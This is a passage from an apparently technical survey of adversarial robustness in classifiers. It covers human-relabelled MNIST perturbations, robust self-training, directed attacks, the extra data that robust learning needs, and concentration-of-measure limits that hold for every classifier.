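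The researchers built these examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit toward it within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

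The automated attacks succeeded 21% of the time at a radius of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 37% of the time at 0.4. The hand-made images succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. On altered digits within 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the human labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at R = 0.3 never did. Both networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so this difference did not show up in test accuracy.

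The numbers of relabelled images are small, but results from a certified model support the same conclusion. The model is guaranteed to give at least 87% of test digits their original label under every perturbation of radius 0.4. On the automated examples at that radius, it returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people's labels for the altered images 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the perturbation has changed the digit.

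Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii up to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii were more robust in the standard sense but agreed less with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these digits than undefended ones. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but at large radii the networks still did worse than an undefended one.

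Such a model can keep its clean accuracy because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8 in general, but it works fairly well within MNIST and remains useful under an attack of radius 0.4. Training at a large radius encourages the model to use such features, and the data set contains no natural digits that the model would misclassify as a result.

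Choosing a better radius only partly solves the problem. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird intact. A model that gives the same label after every change of that size must misclassify the pineapple image, and a smaller radius excludes some changes that preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task.

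### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not trade off on common image benchmarks. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table lists the smallest distances.

| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual attack radius |
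|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

A handful of duplicated or very noisy images were first removed from the last two data sets. Images of different classes are always more than twice the attack radius apart, so the balls of that radius around them do not overlap.

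If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors under attacks of radius r. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an original input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays correct. The no-trade-off argument applies because no allowed perturbation takes an input into another class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost in practice comes from current training methods, especially from poor generalisation to new images. They found that combining robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

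Their theorem concerns whole classes, but they measured finite samples, and they acknowledge that the result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the Gaussian example, the chance that any two from opposite classes lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 2 is less than one in 10⁵⁰, because a pair would have to agree closely on all 900 weak features at once. The measured separation would therefore almost certainly be at least ten times the attack radius of 0.2, yet the trade-off on new inputs is severe.

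The MNIST figures raise a similar problem. At a radius of 0.3, the balls do not overlap, because twice the radius is 0.6, which is less than the measured separation of 0.737. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in 21 of 100 images at that radius. The altered digits are not in MNIST, so the measured distances do not include them. Yang and colleagues' measurements make it likely that a network can fit the benchmarks robustly at the usual radii, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for all the images people can label.

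### Model classes that are too simple

A richer model class would not have helped in the examples so far, but it removes the trade-off in an example from *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019). Each of n coordinates equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite label with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

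With n = 40,000, summing the coordinates gives a signed score with mean 800 and standard deviation 200, so the linear classifier that uses this sum has a clean error of about 0.003%. The attacker can move the sum by 20,000 and flip nearly every answer. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely, so its robust error is also about 0.003%. The perturbations here erase no information about the class, but no linear classifier stays accurate on perturbed inputs.

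With a linear classifier, lowering the clean error raises the robust error. A classifier that uses a single coordinate has a clean error and a robust error of 49%, since a change of 0.5 cannot flip the coordinate's sign. With three equally weighted coordinates, the clean error falls to 48.5%, but the robust error rises to 87%, because all three must agree with the label to withstand the attack. Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, the robust error plus some fixed power of the clean error is at least 1.

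Rounding is easy to compute, but Nakkiran's second example needs a far more complex classifier. The input is a string of bits plus one coordinate whose value differs slightly depending on the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate, but an attacker can erase the difference, and the model must then compute the label from the bits with a function that takes exponential time. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no robust classifier is practical to run. Nakkiran grants that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect.

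### How far the boundary moves

If the class of models is completely flexible and the radius small, adversarial training changes the ideal classifier only a little. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, let a classifier be any division of the input space into two regions. They compare the division with the lowest clean error to one with the lowest robust error at radius ε, and measure the largest distance from a point in either region to the corresponding region of the other classifier, within a bounded part of the space. They prove that this distance is at most

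- C√ε if the true boundary may have corners, and
- Cε if the true boundary is smooth.

The proof assumes that the class probabilities vary smoothly near the boundary and cross at a nonzero slope. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε when the dimension d is large. The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on d.

A sharp corner in the decision boundary adds more robust error than a rounded one, because the attacker threatens every input within ε of the boundary, which adds a penalty of roughly ε times the boundary's length. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner over a distance r shortens the boundary in proportion to r and so reduces the penalty by about εr. It also misclassifies a small area near the tip, which adds about r³ to the error. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε.

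Near a smooth true boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so moving the classifier's boundary a distance t from the true one adds clean error only of order t². The Gaussian table is consistent with this. At a radius of 0.01, the boundary turns by 2.7 degrees and the clean error hardly changes.

The same table shows a turn of 56 degrees at a radius of 0.1. The theorem allows this because its constant C can be large. For smooth boundaries, C typically grows in proportion to the dimension, and it also depends on how sharply the class probabilities cross. The conflict in the example of Tsipras and colleagues holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a conflict within linear classifiers and contrast it with their own flexible class. Removing the conflict therefore requires a smaller radius than the one Tsipras and colleagues consider, rather than a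 more flexible class.

The bound concerns one fixed distribution as ε shrinks. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) instead considers the worst distribution in a broad family. It measures excess robust error, which is robust error minus the lowest possible clean error. The worst-case excess depends on how smoothly the label's probability varies with the input and on how many inputs have nearly even odds. In one typical case, the probability changes at a bounded rate, and the share of inputs whose probability lies within t of one half is at most of order √t. With unlimited data, the lowest excess robust error a defender can guarantee is then of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at ε = 0.01 if we ignore constant factors.

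This loss of accuracy comes from narrow bands where the more likely label differs from the surrounding one. A classifier that keeps a band of width h is vulnerable on inputs within ε of the band's edges. It can instead erase the band by predicting the surrounding label throughout, which adds clean error of order h². Erasing causes less error under attack when h is below about √ε. At an attack radius of 0.01, a robust classifier therefore erases bands up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the radius, and misclassifies most inputs inside them even without an attack. The target keeps every band, yet admits no consistent attacks.

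A defender may refuse to give up that much accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang therefore cap the excess clean error at a budget b and find three regimes. In the same case, up to constant factors, they are:

| Budget b for excess clean error | Lowest guaranteed excess robust error | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight: below ε^(3/2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.1 for any b below 0.001 |
| Moderate: from ε^(3/2) to ε^(3/4) | ε/b^(1/3) | 0.05 at b = 0.008 |
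| Loose: above ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 for any b above 0.03 |

Giving up more clean accuracy increases robustness only in the moderate regime. Below it, the budget is too small to erase the bands that matter, and above it, the classifier has already erased every band worth erasing. In a simulation with 3,000 training examples, the excess robust error likewise stayed nearly flat at small budgets, fell over an intermediate range and then levelled off.

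## What limited data does to robust training

Training on perturbations that leave the target's score unchanged doesn't reduce accuracy when data is unlimited, but it can raise the error when there are few examples. Many different weight vectors then fit the original and perturbed examples equally well, and training may produce one that generalizes poorly.

### How a correct example can raise the error

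Raghunathan and colleagues study this in noiseless linear regression, where the target is the number ⟨w⋆, x⟩ rather than its sign. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. They analyse the shortest of these, the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

Their simplest example has three dimensions. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), which has the true value 1. The minimum-norm solution is (0, 0, 1). The input (1, 1, 0) also has the true value 1, so it is a consistent perturbation of the first input, though a large one. When it is added to the training data, the minimum-norm solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved halfway to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now off by 0.5.

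The clean error here is the mean squared error, which is the sum of the squared mistakes in the weights, each multiplied by the variance of its coordinate. If the first two coordinates have variances 1 and 10, the extra example raises the clean error from 1 to 2.75. If both have variance 1, the same example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.

In both cases the extra example reduces the angle between the learned weights and the true weights from 45 degrees to 30. Extra examples turn the learned weights toward the true ones whenever the data is noiseless, because the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the directions that the training inputs span, and more inputs span more directions. The harm arises because training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which treats all coordinates alike, while weight errors on high-variance coordinates cause larger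 prediction errors.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding extra points lowers the clean error by

vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the extra points reveal, and u is the part that stays hidden. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and u = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the two terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75.

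The error cannot rise if all variances are equal, or if the original and extra points together span the whole space. In the example, adding the input (0, 1, 1) forces the second weight back to zero and recovers the target exactly. The danger is therefore in learning only some of the target's invariances, which can easily happen with attacks on a small training set. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks had a higher clean error than ordinary ones, and the gap shrank as the training set grew, which fits this account.

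### Robust self-training

The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse is robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robust error. It uses extra inputs without labels:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples and let it label the extra inputs.
2. Train a second model on both sets, with a penalty for wrong answers on the inputs themselves and another for wrong answers on their perturbations.

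The unlabelled inputs show the directions in which the data vary most. The method is restricted to models that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under the allowed perturbations. Of these, it picks the one whose predictions on natural inputs are closest to the ordinary model's.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the attacker can add or subtract the shift (1, 1, −1). Adding it to the first training input gives the second. For Gaussian inputs, the errors are as follows.

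| Training | Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the consistent perturbation | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Plain training on perturbed examples lowers the robust error but raises the clean error. Robust self-training lowers both because it makes most of the required change in the first weight, where a change alters fewer predictions.

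For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training has a clean error no higher than the ordinary model's, and a robust error equal to its own clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs and a known set of consistent perturbations. It does not show that robust self-training performs as well as plain training on perturbations. If the true weights were (0, 1, 1), robust self-training would have an error of 9.1, only slightly below the ordinary model's 10, while plain training on perturbations would have an error of 2.75.

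Another test of the method used CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a 20-step gradient attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output separately from mistakes on clean inputs.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
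| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD, robust self-training recovers a bit more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training lost, and raises accuracy under attack by 13 points. Ordinary self-training on the same extra images gives almost no robustness, so the images alone do not explain this. But clean accuracy is 3.4 points below that of ordinary training, so the guarantee from linear regression does not fully carry over to networks at this radius. At smaller radii, the method had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training-set size tested.

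In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason why unlabelled inputs help. They split the expected robust loss into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability means that the prediction stays the same under perturbation, and checking this requires no label. They show that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

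### Fitting the training data exactly

Equal variances rule out the harm in the three-dimensional example, but they do not make an exact fit safe under attack. Donhauser and colleagues prove this for noiseless linear regression with inputs of variance 1 in every coordinate and a target of length 1. Let a be the squared error of the learned weights along the target's direction and b the squared length of their part perpendicular to it. The clean error is a + b. Against consistent ℓ2 attacks of radius ε, the error becomes

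a + (1 + ε²)b + √(8ε²b(a + b)/π).

A consistent attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part, so b now matters more than a. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which increases a and decreases b.

When there are four times as many dimensions as examples, the minimum-norm solution recovers about a quarter of the target, and its component perpendicular to the target has a squared length of about 0.19. The table compares this solution with the same weights halved, which is a crude approximation of ridge regression.

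| Weights | a | b | Clean error | Error under attack, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Halved | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| All zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under attack, the exact fit does slightly worse than predicting zero for every input, even though every training label is correct. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, because the weights start at zero and training ends before they reach their full length.

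In classification, only the direction of the weights matters, so regularisation can help only by changing that direction. Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.1, with 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and a target that depends on one coordinate. As they weakened the ridge penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the perturbed training data. Weakening the penalty further substantially increased both the clean and the robust error on new inputs. Running gradient descent for too long had the same effect.

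About 8% of the training perturbations at this radius could cross the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. They therefore repeated the experiment with only consistent perturbations, and the harm remained. They also derived exact formulas for the errors in the high-dimensional limit, which predict that regularisation helps with both kinds of training.

It is less certain why the direction gets worse, but Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that sparsity explains it. When the weight vector is short, the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training favours a large average margin and, because of the ℓ∞ attack, a small ℓ1 norm, which suits a sparse target. When the weight vector is long, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. In 8,000 dimensions, 1,000 random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so raising every margin takes small weights on many coordinates, all of which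 an ℓ∞ attacker can use. Their simulations support this conjecture, although their formulas give little insight into the cause.

One odd result also fits the conjecture. Flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unregularised model, because it made an exact fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, so this is no reason to add wrong labels. For classification, the benefit of early stopping rests on simulations alone. (Deep networks show a similar pattern, known as robust overfitting.)

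### Attacks along the signal

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that training on perturbations can increase the error under attack. They consider "directed" attacks, which use their whole perturbation budget on the features that indicate the class.

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input is sy, so it always reveals the label, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by at most ε < s, so its sign always remains correct. The defender trains against the same kind of attack with radius R < s and continues until the weights reach the maximum-margin direction. There are fewer than d − 1 training examples, so a boundary based on the noise coordinates alone can separate them. Let M be the largest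 margin of such a boundary, which is roughly √(d/n) when d is much larger than n. The robust error is then

Φ(−(s − R)(s − ε)/M),

which rises with R for every attack radius, including zero.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the training inputs are (6, 4) with label +1 and (−6, −4) with label −1, and only the first coordinate determines the true label. The maximum-margin direction is (6, 4), which is 34 degrees from the target direction. Training with R = 4.5 moves the inputs to (1.5, 4) and (−1.5, −4), so the maximum-margin direction becomes (1.5, 4), which is 69 degrees from the target. The useful difference in the first coordinate has shrunk while the accidental difference in the second has not, so the model relies mostly on the second coordinate. It is now less sensitive to changes in the first coordinate, but it makes so many more mistakes that the robust error rises.

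The next table applies the formula to one of the settings they simulated, where s = 6, d = 1,000 and n = 50, so M ≈ 4.4. The last column is the consistent robust error against an ℓ2 attacker with radius 1 who can change only the noise coordinates.

| Training radius R | Angle to the target | Clean error | Error under directed attack, ε = 4.5 | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36° | practically 0 | 2% | practically 0 |
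| 3 | 56° | 0.002% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 71° | 2% | 30% | 15% |

The effect occurs only when data is scarce. Once n exceeds about 2d, no boundary in the noise coordinates can separate random labels. Putting any weight on those coordinates then reduces the smallest margin, so the maximum-margin direction is exactly the target's for any R below s that the defender chooses.

Clarysse and colleagues call their directed attacks consistent because the true label stays the same. None of these attacks is consistent under the stricter definition of Vilucchio and colleagues, because each one changes the first coordinate and therefore the target's score. The theorem still matters for strictly consistent attacks, because training against directed attacks turns the weights away from the target. The last column of the table shows that this makes the model vulnerable to attacks that were harmless before.

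The theorem also holds for small ℓ1 balls, where the worst perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. It does not extend to the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. In image experiments with those balls, Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training helped even with few examples.

In their 2022 preprint, Clarysse and colleagues tested directed attacks on photographs using Waterbirds, a data set of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. One attack brightened or darkened the bird by up to 0.3, and the other added motion blur to it. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so ordinary training gave a clean error below 10% even with the smallest training sets. With 20 images, the robust error rose with the training radius under both attacks. With 50 images, adversarial training already helped against blur, but it took about 200 to help against changes in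 lighting. They also report the reversal on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could black out a square of 2 by 2 pixels.

In the experiments, as in the linear model, training with a weaker attack gave a better result than training with an exhaustive search for the worst one, contrary to the usual advice. Early stopping did not remove the harm. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that robust self-training might not help either, because directed attacks weaken every feature that matters, but they did not test this.

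The attacks on photographs also preserve the label, but they arguably change the target's score, because people may be less sure what a darkened bird is.

### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or model. They found similar gaps on popular image data sets and suggested that the need for more data partly explains why robust classifiers are hard to train.

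A Gaussian example shows how such a gap arises. Let two classes have means +μ and −μ, where μ is 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, and let each coordinate have noise with standard deviation 5. The model's weights are the average of yx over n training examples. The attacker can change every coordinate by 0.5, which leaves a typical input's true score ten standard deviations from zero, so the attack practically never changes the more likely label. The errors for a typical training set are approximately:

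| Training examples | Clean error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

A single example gives an excellent classifier. Each weight is off by about 5, but on a new input these errors mostly cancel. An attacker can make them add up, and can do so almost as well without changing the target's score. If the noise grows like d^(1/4), one example gives the same clean error in any dimension, but the number of examples needed for robustness grows like √d. This calculation covers only the averaging method, whereas the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every method.

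*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. As Raghunathan and colleagues describe this work, the gap under weak attacks first widens and then closes as the training set grows, but under attacks strong enough to change the true label, it persists even with infinite data.

### Interpolation with noisy labels

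Donhauser and colleagues showed that particular exact fits are fragile, but not that all of them are. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that in one setting with noisy labels, every method, including any neural network, that fits the training data exactly or nearly so is fragile.

Without an attacker, a model can fit noisy training labels exactly with little increase in its error on new inputs. It can match a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and fit the noisy labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs, where new inputs rarely fall. An attacker, however, can move an input into one of these neighbourhoods, where the model predicts that training example's noisy label.

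For true functions with bounded slope and inputs spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube, the best worst-case squared error of an interpolating method is of order

ε² + n^(−2/(2+d)) + nε^d

as long as nε^d is small. The first term comes from changes in the true function within the attack radius, and the second is the ordinary cost of learning from n examples. Only the third is due to interpolation. It is proportional to the expected number of training inputs within reach. Once that number is around one or more, the error no longer goes to zero as data accumulate, and eventually it grows like log(nε^d). Methods that leave errors of order √(log n) on the training data avoid the extra term.

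Peng and Yang prove that the extra term is unavoidable by using a true function that is zero everywhere. No perturbation can change this function's value, so all the damage in this part of the proof comes from consistent attacks.

More data can make an interpolating method worse. In one simulation with a single input variable and an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the error of a smooth estimate from 0.19 to 0.12. It raised the error of an interpolating method from 1.2 to 2.2, even though that method has the best possible convergence rate without an attack.

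They also trained a network on 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its error on clean inputs rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while its error under attacks of radius 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. Error under attack was lowest after 20 passes, and clean error after 30. When the network used all seven input variables, the attack added less error late in training.

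That last result matches the theory, because training inputs lie farther apart in higher dimensions. If 60,000 inputs were spread evenly over a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, an ℓ∞ attacker would need a radius of about 0.49 to have one training input within reach on average. The usual radii are smaller, so the extra term is negligible for such inputs. Real images are far from evenly spread, so the theorem does not determine how much fitting noisy labels exactly harms an image classifier.

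## Limits that hold for every classifier

Most of the limits so far depend on the model class, the amount of data or the training method. According to a more general argument, some vulnerability remains whatever the defender does:

1. The classifier gives wrong answers on some share of inputs. These inputs form its error region.
2. The input distribution is concentrated, meaning that almost all inputs lie close to any region that holds more than a tiny share of them.
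3. Almost every input therefore lies close to an error.

Under the error-region definition used here, an attack succeeds if it moves an input to a point that the model misclassifies. Neither premise depends on how the defender trained the model, so the conclusion also covers adversarially trained models.

### The proof for Gaussian inputs

Let each of the d coordinates be an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let p be the model's clean error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott and colleagues build on, gives a lower bound on the share of inputs within Euclidean distance ε of an error:

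P(an error lies within ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

The bound is exact when the error region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the model is wrong whenever the first coordinate is below −2.33σ, which happens for 1% of inputs. An input is within ε of this region when its first coordinate is below −2.33σ + ε, which has probability Φ(−2.33 + ε/σ). Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that no other region of the same probability has fewer inputs within ε of it.

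For comparison, suppose the model is wrong on the longest 1% of inputs. At d = 784, the average length is about 28σ and the standard deviation is only about 0.7σ, so the longest 1% are at least about 1.65σ longer than the median. Half of all inputs are then within 1.65σ of an error, compared with 2.33σ for the half-space.

With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of a misclassified input, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. A typical input has length σ√d, which is 28σ at d = 784 and 388σ at d = 150,528. The median perturbation needed to cause an error is therefore at most about 8% of the input's length in the lower dimension and 0.6% in the higher one.

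To increase the median distance, the defender has to reduce the error very quickly:

| Median distance to an error | Largest clean error that permits it |
|---|---|
| 2.33σ | 1% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |
| 4σ | one in 32,000 |
| 5σ | one in 3.5 million |

Even 5σ is 1.3% of a typical input's length at d = 150,528. For a median distance of 10% of that length, the error rate must be at most 0.26% at d = 784 and below one in 10³⁰⁰ at d = 150,528.

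### How much room training has

Training can change the size and shape of the error region. For a linear classifier with a linear target, the region is the pair of wedges described earlier. At a clean error of 1%, half of all inputs lie within about 0.66σ of a wedge. Reducing the error further barely helps, because the median distance rises only to 0.67σ as the error approaches zero.

A classifier with the same 1% error could have a median distance of 2.33σ, 3.5 times as large, if all its errors lay in one half-space. This also explains how adversarial training can improve robustness while raising the clean error. If a model is far from the limit, its median distance can increase even as its error rises from 1% to 2%, because the limit at 2% is still 2.05σ. Only a model already at the limit must reduce its error to become more robust.

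### Other concentrated distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument well beyond Gaussians. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region holding at least half of all inputs. For the Gaussian, α(b) = Φ(−b/σ). The theorem assumes a clean error above α(b).

First, more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Suppose instead that at least half were farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, at most a share α(b) of inputs could lie farther than b from this half. But all the errors do, and they make up more than α(b) of the inputs, which is a contradiction.

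Second, the inputs within b of an error make up more than half of all inputs. All but a share α(b′) of inputs therefore lie within b′ of this majority, and so within b + b′ of an error. For the Gaussian with an error rate of 1%, b and b′ are both 2.33σ, which gives the same 4.65σ as before.

The theorem is useful when α falls quickly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody consider normal Lévy families, in which α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²d) for some constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1. These families include uniform distributions on a sphere, ball or cube, as well as Gaussians. If the clean error stays fixed as the dimension d grows, a perturbation of order 1/√d can turn almost every input into an error. The clean error must fall exponentially with d to keep a typical input a fixed distance from every error.

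Another limit holds for any distribution with independent coordinates. The attacker may replace some coordinates with any values that can occur. If the clean error is 1%, changing 3.03√d of the d coordinates is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. That is 85 coordinates when d = 784 and 1,178 when d = 150,528.

These results prove that nearby errors exist, but an attacker also has to find them. For independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds an error within the same distance, up to a constant factor. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the dimension, given samples from the distribution and a way to check whether a point is an error. The search has to adapt to earlier answers, since the paper also proves that methods with a fixed list of queries can need exponentially many.

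### Classes with bounded density

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) counts an attack as successful if the model's answer differs from the original input's class. Under this definition, even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable.

They consider inputs in the unit cube, where every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Each class has its own distribution, and U is the highest value of the density for the class under attack. Suppose the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube. Then a random input from the class is either already misclassified or has a successful ℓ2 attack of radius ε, with probability at least

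1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

If the class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and a radius of 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of inputs in any dimension. A typical point in the cube has length √(d/3), which is 16 at d = 784 and 224 at d = 150,528.

The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes, so only a tiny volume lies farther than ε from that region. The fraction of the class's inputs that are safe is therefore at most U times that volume. A similar theorem holds on the unit sphere. At d = 784, for a class spread evenly over half of the sphere, it implies that attacks of radius 0.1 succeed on at least 97.5% of inputs, counting those already misclassified.

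| | Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the classifier | Its error is not extremely small | It assigns the class to at most half of the space |
| Assumption about the data | The input distribution is concentrated | The class has a density with a moderate maximum |
| An attack succeeds if | the answer is wrong for the perturbed input | the answer differs from the original class |
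| Attacks on a perfect classifier | None | Guaranteed, but they change the true class |

Both theorems apply to any classifier that meets the assumptions, including a neural network after adversarial training.

One could try to avoid these limits by letting the classifier answer "I don't know" on most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could then push inputs into the region where it gives no answer. This would make the classifier less useful, though no answer may be safer than a wrong label.

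### Whether the guaranteed attacks are consistent

Neither theorem requires an attack to keep the target's score. If the classifier is correct at every point of the cube, every attack guaranteed by Shafahi and colleagues crosses the true boundary, so none is consistent.

The attacks from the error-region theorem can also be inconsistent. Suppose the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the model is correct except when that coordinate is below −2.33σ, where it wrongly answers +1. Half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. But a consistent attack cannot change the first coordinate, and the model's answer depends only on that coordinate, so no consistent attack exists.

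For a linear target with Gaussian inputs, applying the isoperimetric inequality separately at each value of the target's score gives a limit on consistent attacks. Among inputs with score s, the remaining d − 1 directions are still Gaussian. If the model misclassifies a share p(s) < 1/2 of these inputs, then at least half of all inputs with score s lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p(s)) of an error with the same score. Moving a correctly classified input to such an error is a consistent attack.

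The result depends on how the errors are distributed across scores. If the model gets 1% of inputs wrong at every score, half of all inputs are within 2.33σ of an error with the same score, as in the unrestricted case. If the errors lie close to the true boundary, most scores have almost no errors, and consistent attacks can require large perturbations.

A linear classifier is of this second kind. At a clean error of 1%, the existence formula for linear classifiers gives a median radius of about 21σ for consistent attacks, compared with 0.66σ for reaching any error. The larger radius is 77% of a typical input's length at d = 784, but only 5.5% at d = 150,528. The fraction therefore still shrinks as the dimension grows, but it starts much higher than the fraction needed to reach any error.

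### ℓ∞ attacks

The universal limits are much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which most image experiments use. Prescott and colleagues extend the Gaussian inequality to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2. When the coordinates are independent and have equal variances, the best error region against ℓ∞ attacks is a half-space that depends on a single coordinate.

With an error of 1%, the median ℓ∞ distance to this half-space is 2.33σ, the same as in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker with this radius can change every coordinate by more than two standard deviations, so the perturbation is not small. The share of inputs within 0.1σ of an error can be as low as 1.3%.

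The result is similar on the cube. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the classifier checks whether one pixel exceeds one half, an attack of radius 4/255 can change its answer on only 3.1% of inputs. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples show that their weak ℓ∞ guarantee is nearly the best possible.

Linear classifiers with many nonzero weights are far more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks than those with few. Concentration does not require a classifier to have many nonzero weights, but the target might require them, in which case a classifier that ignores most coordinates is inaccurate.

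### Classifiers without errors

The error-region theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, which a learner can find in special cases such as the earlier one where every true weight is +1 or −1.

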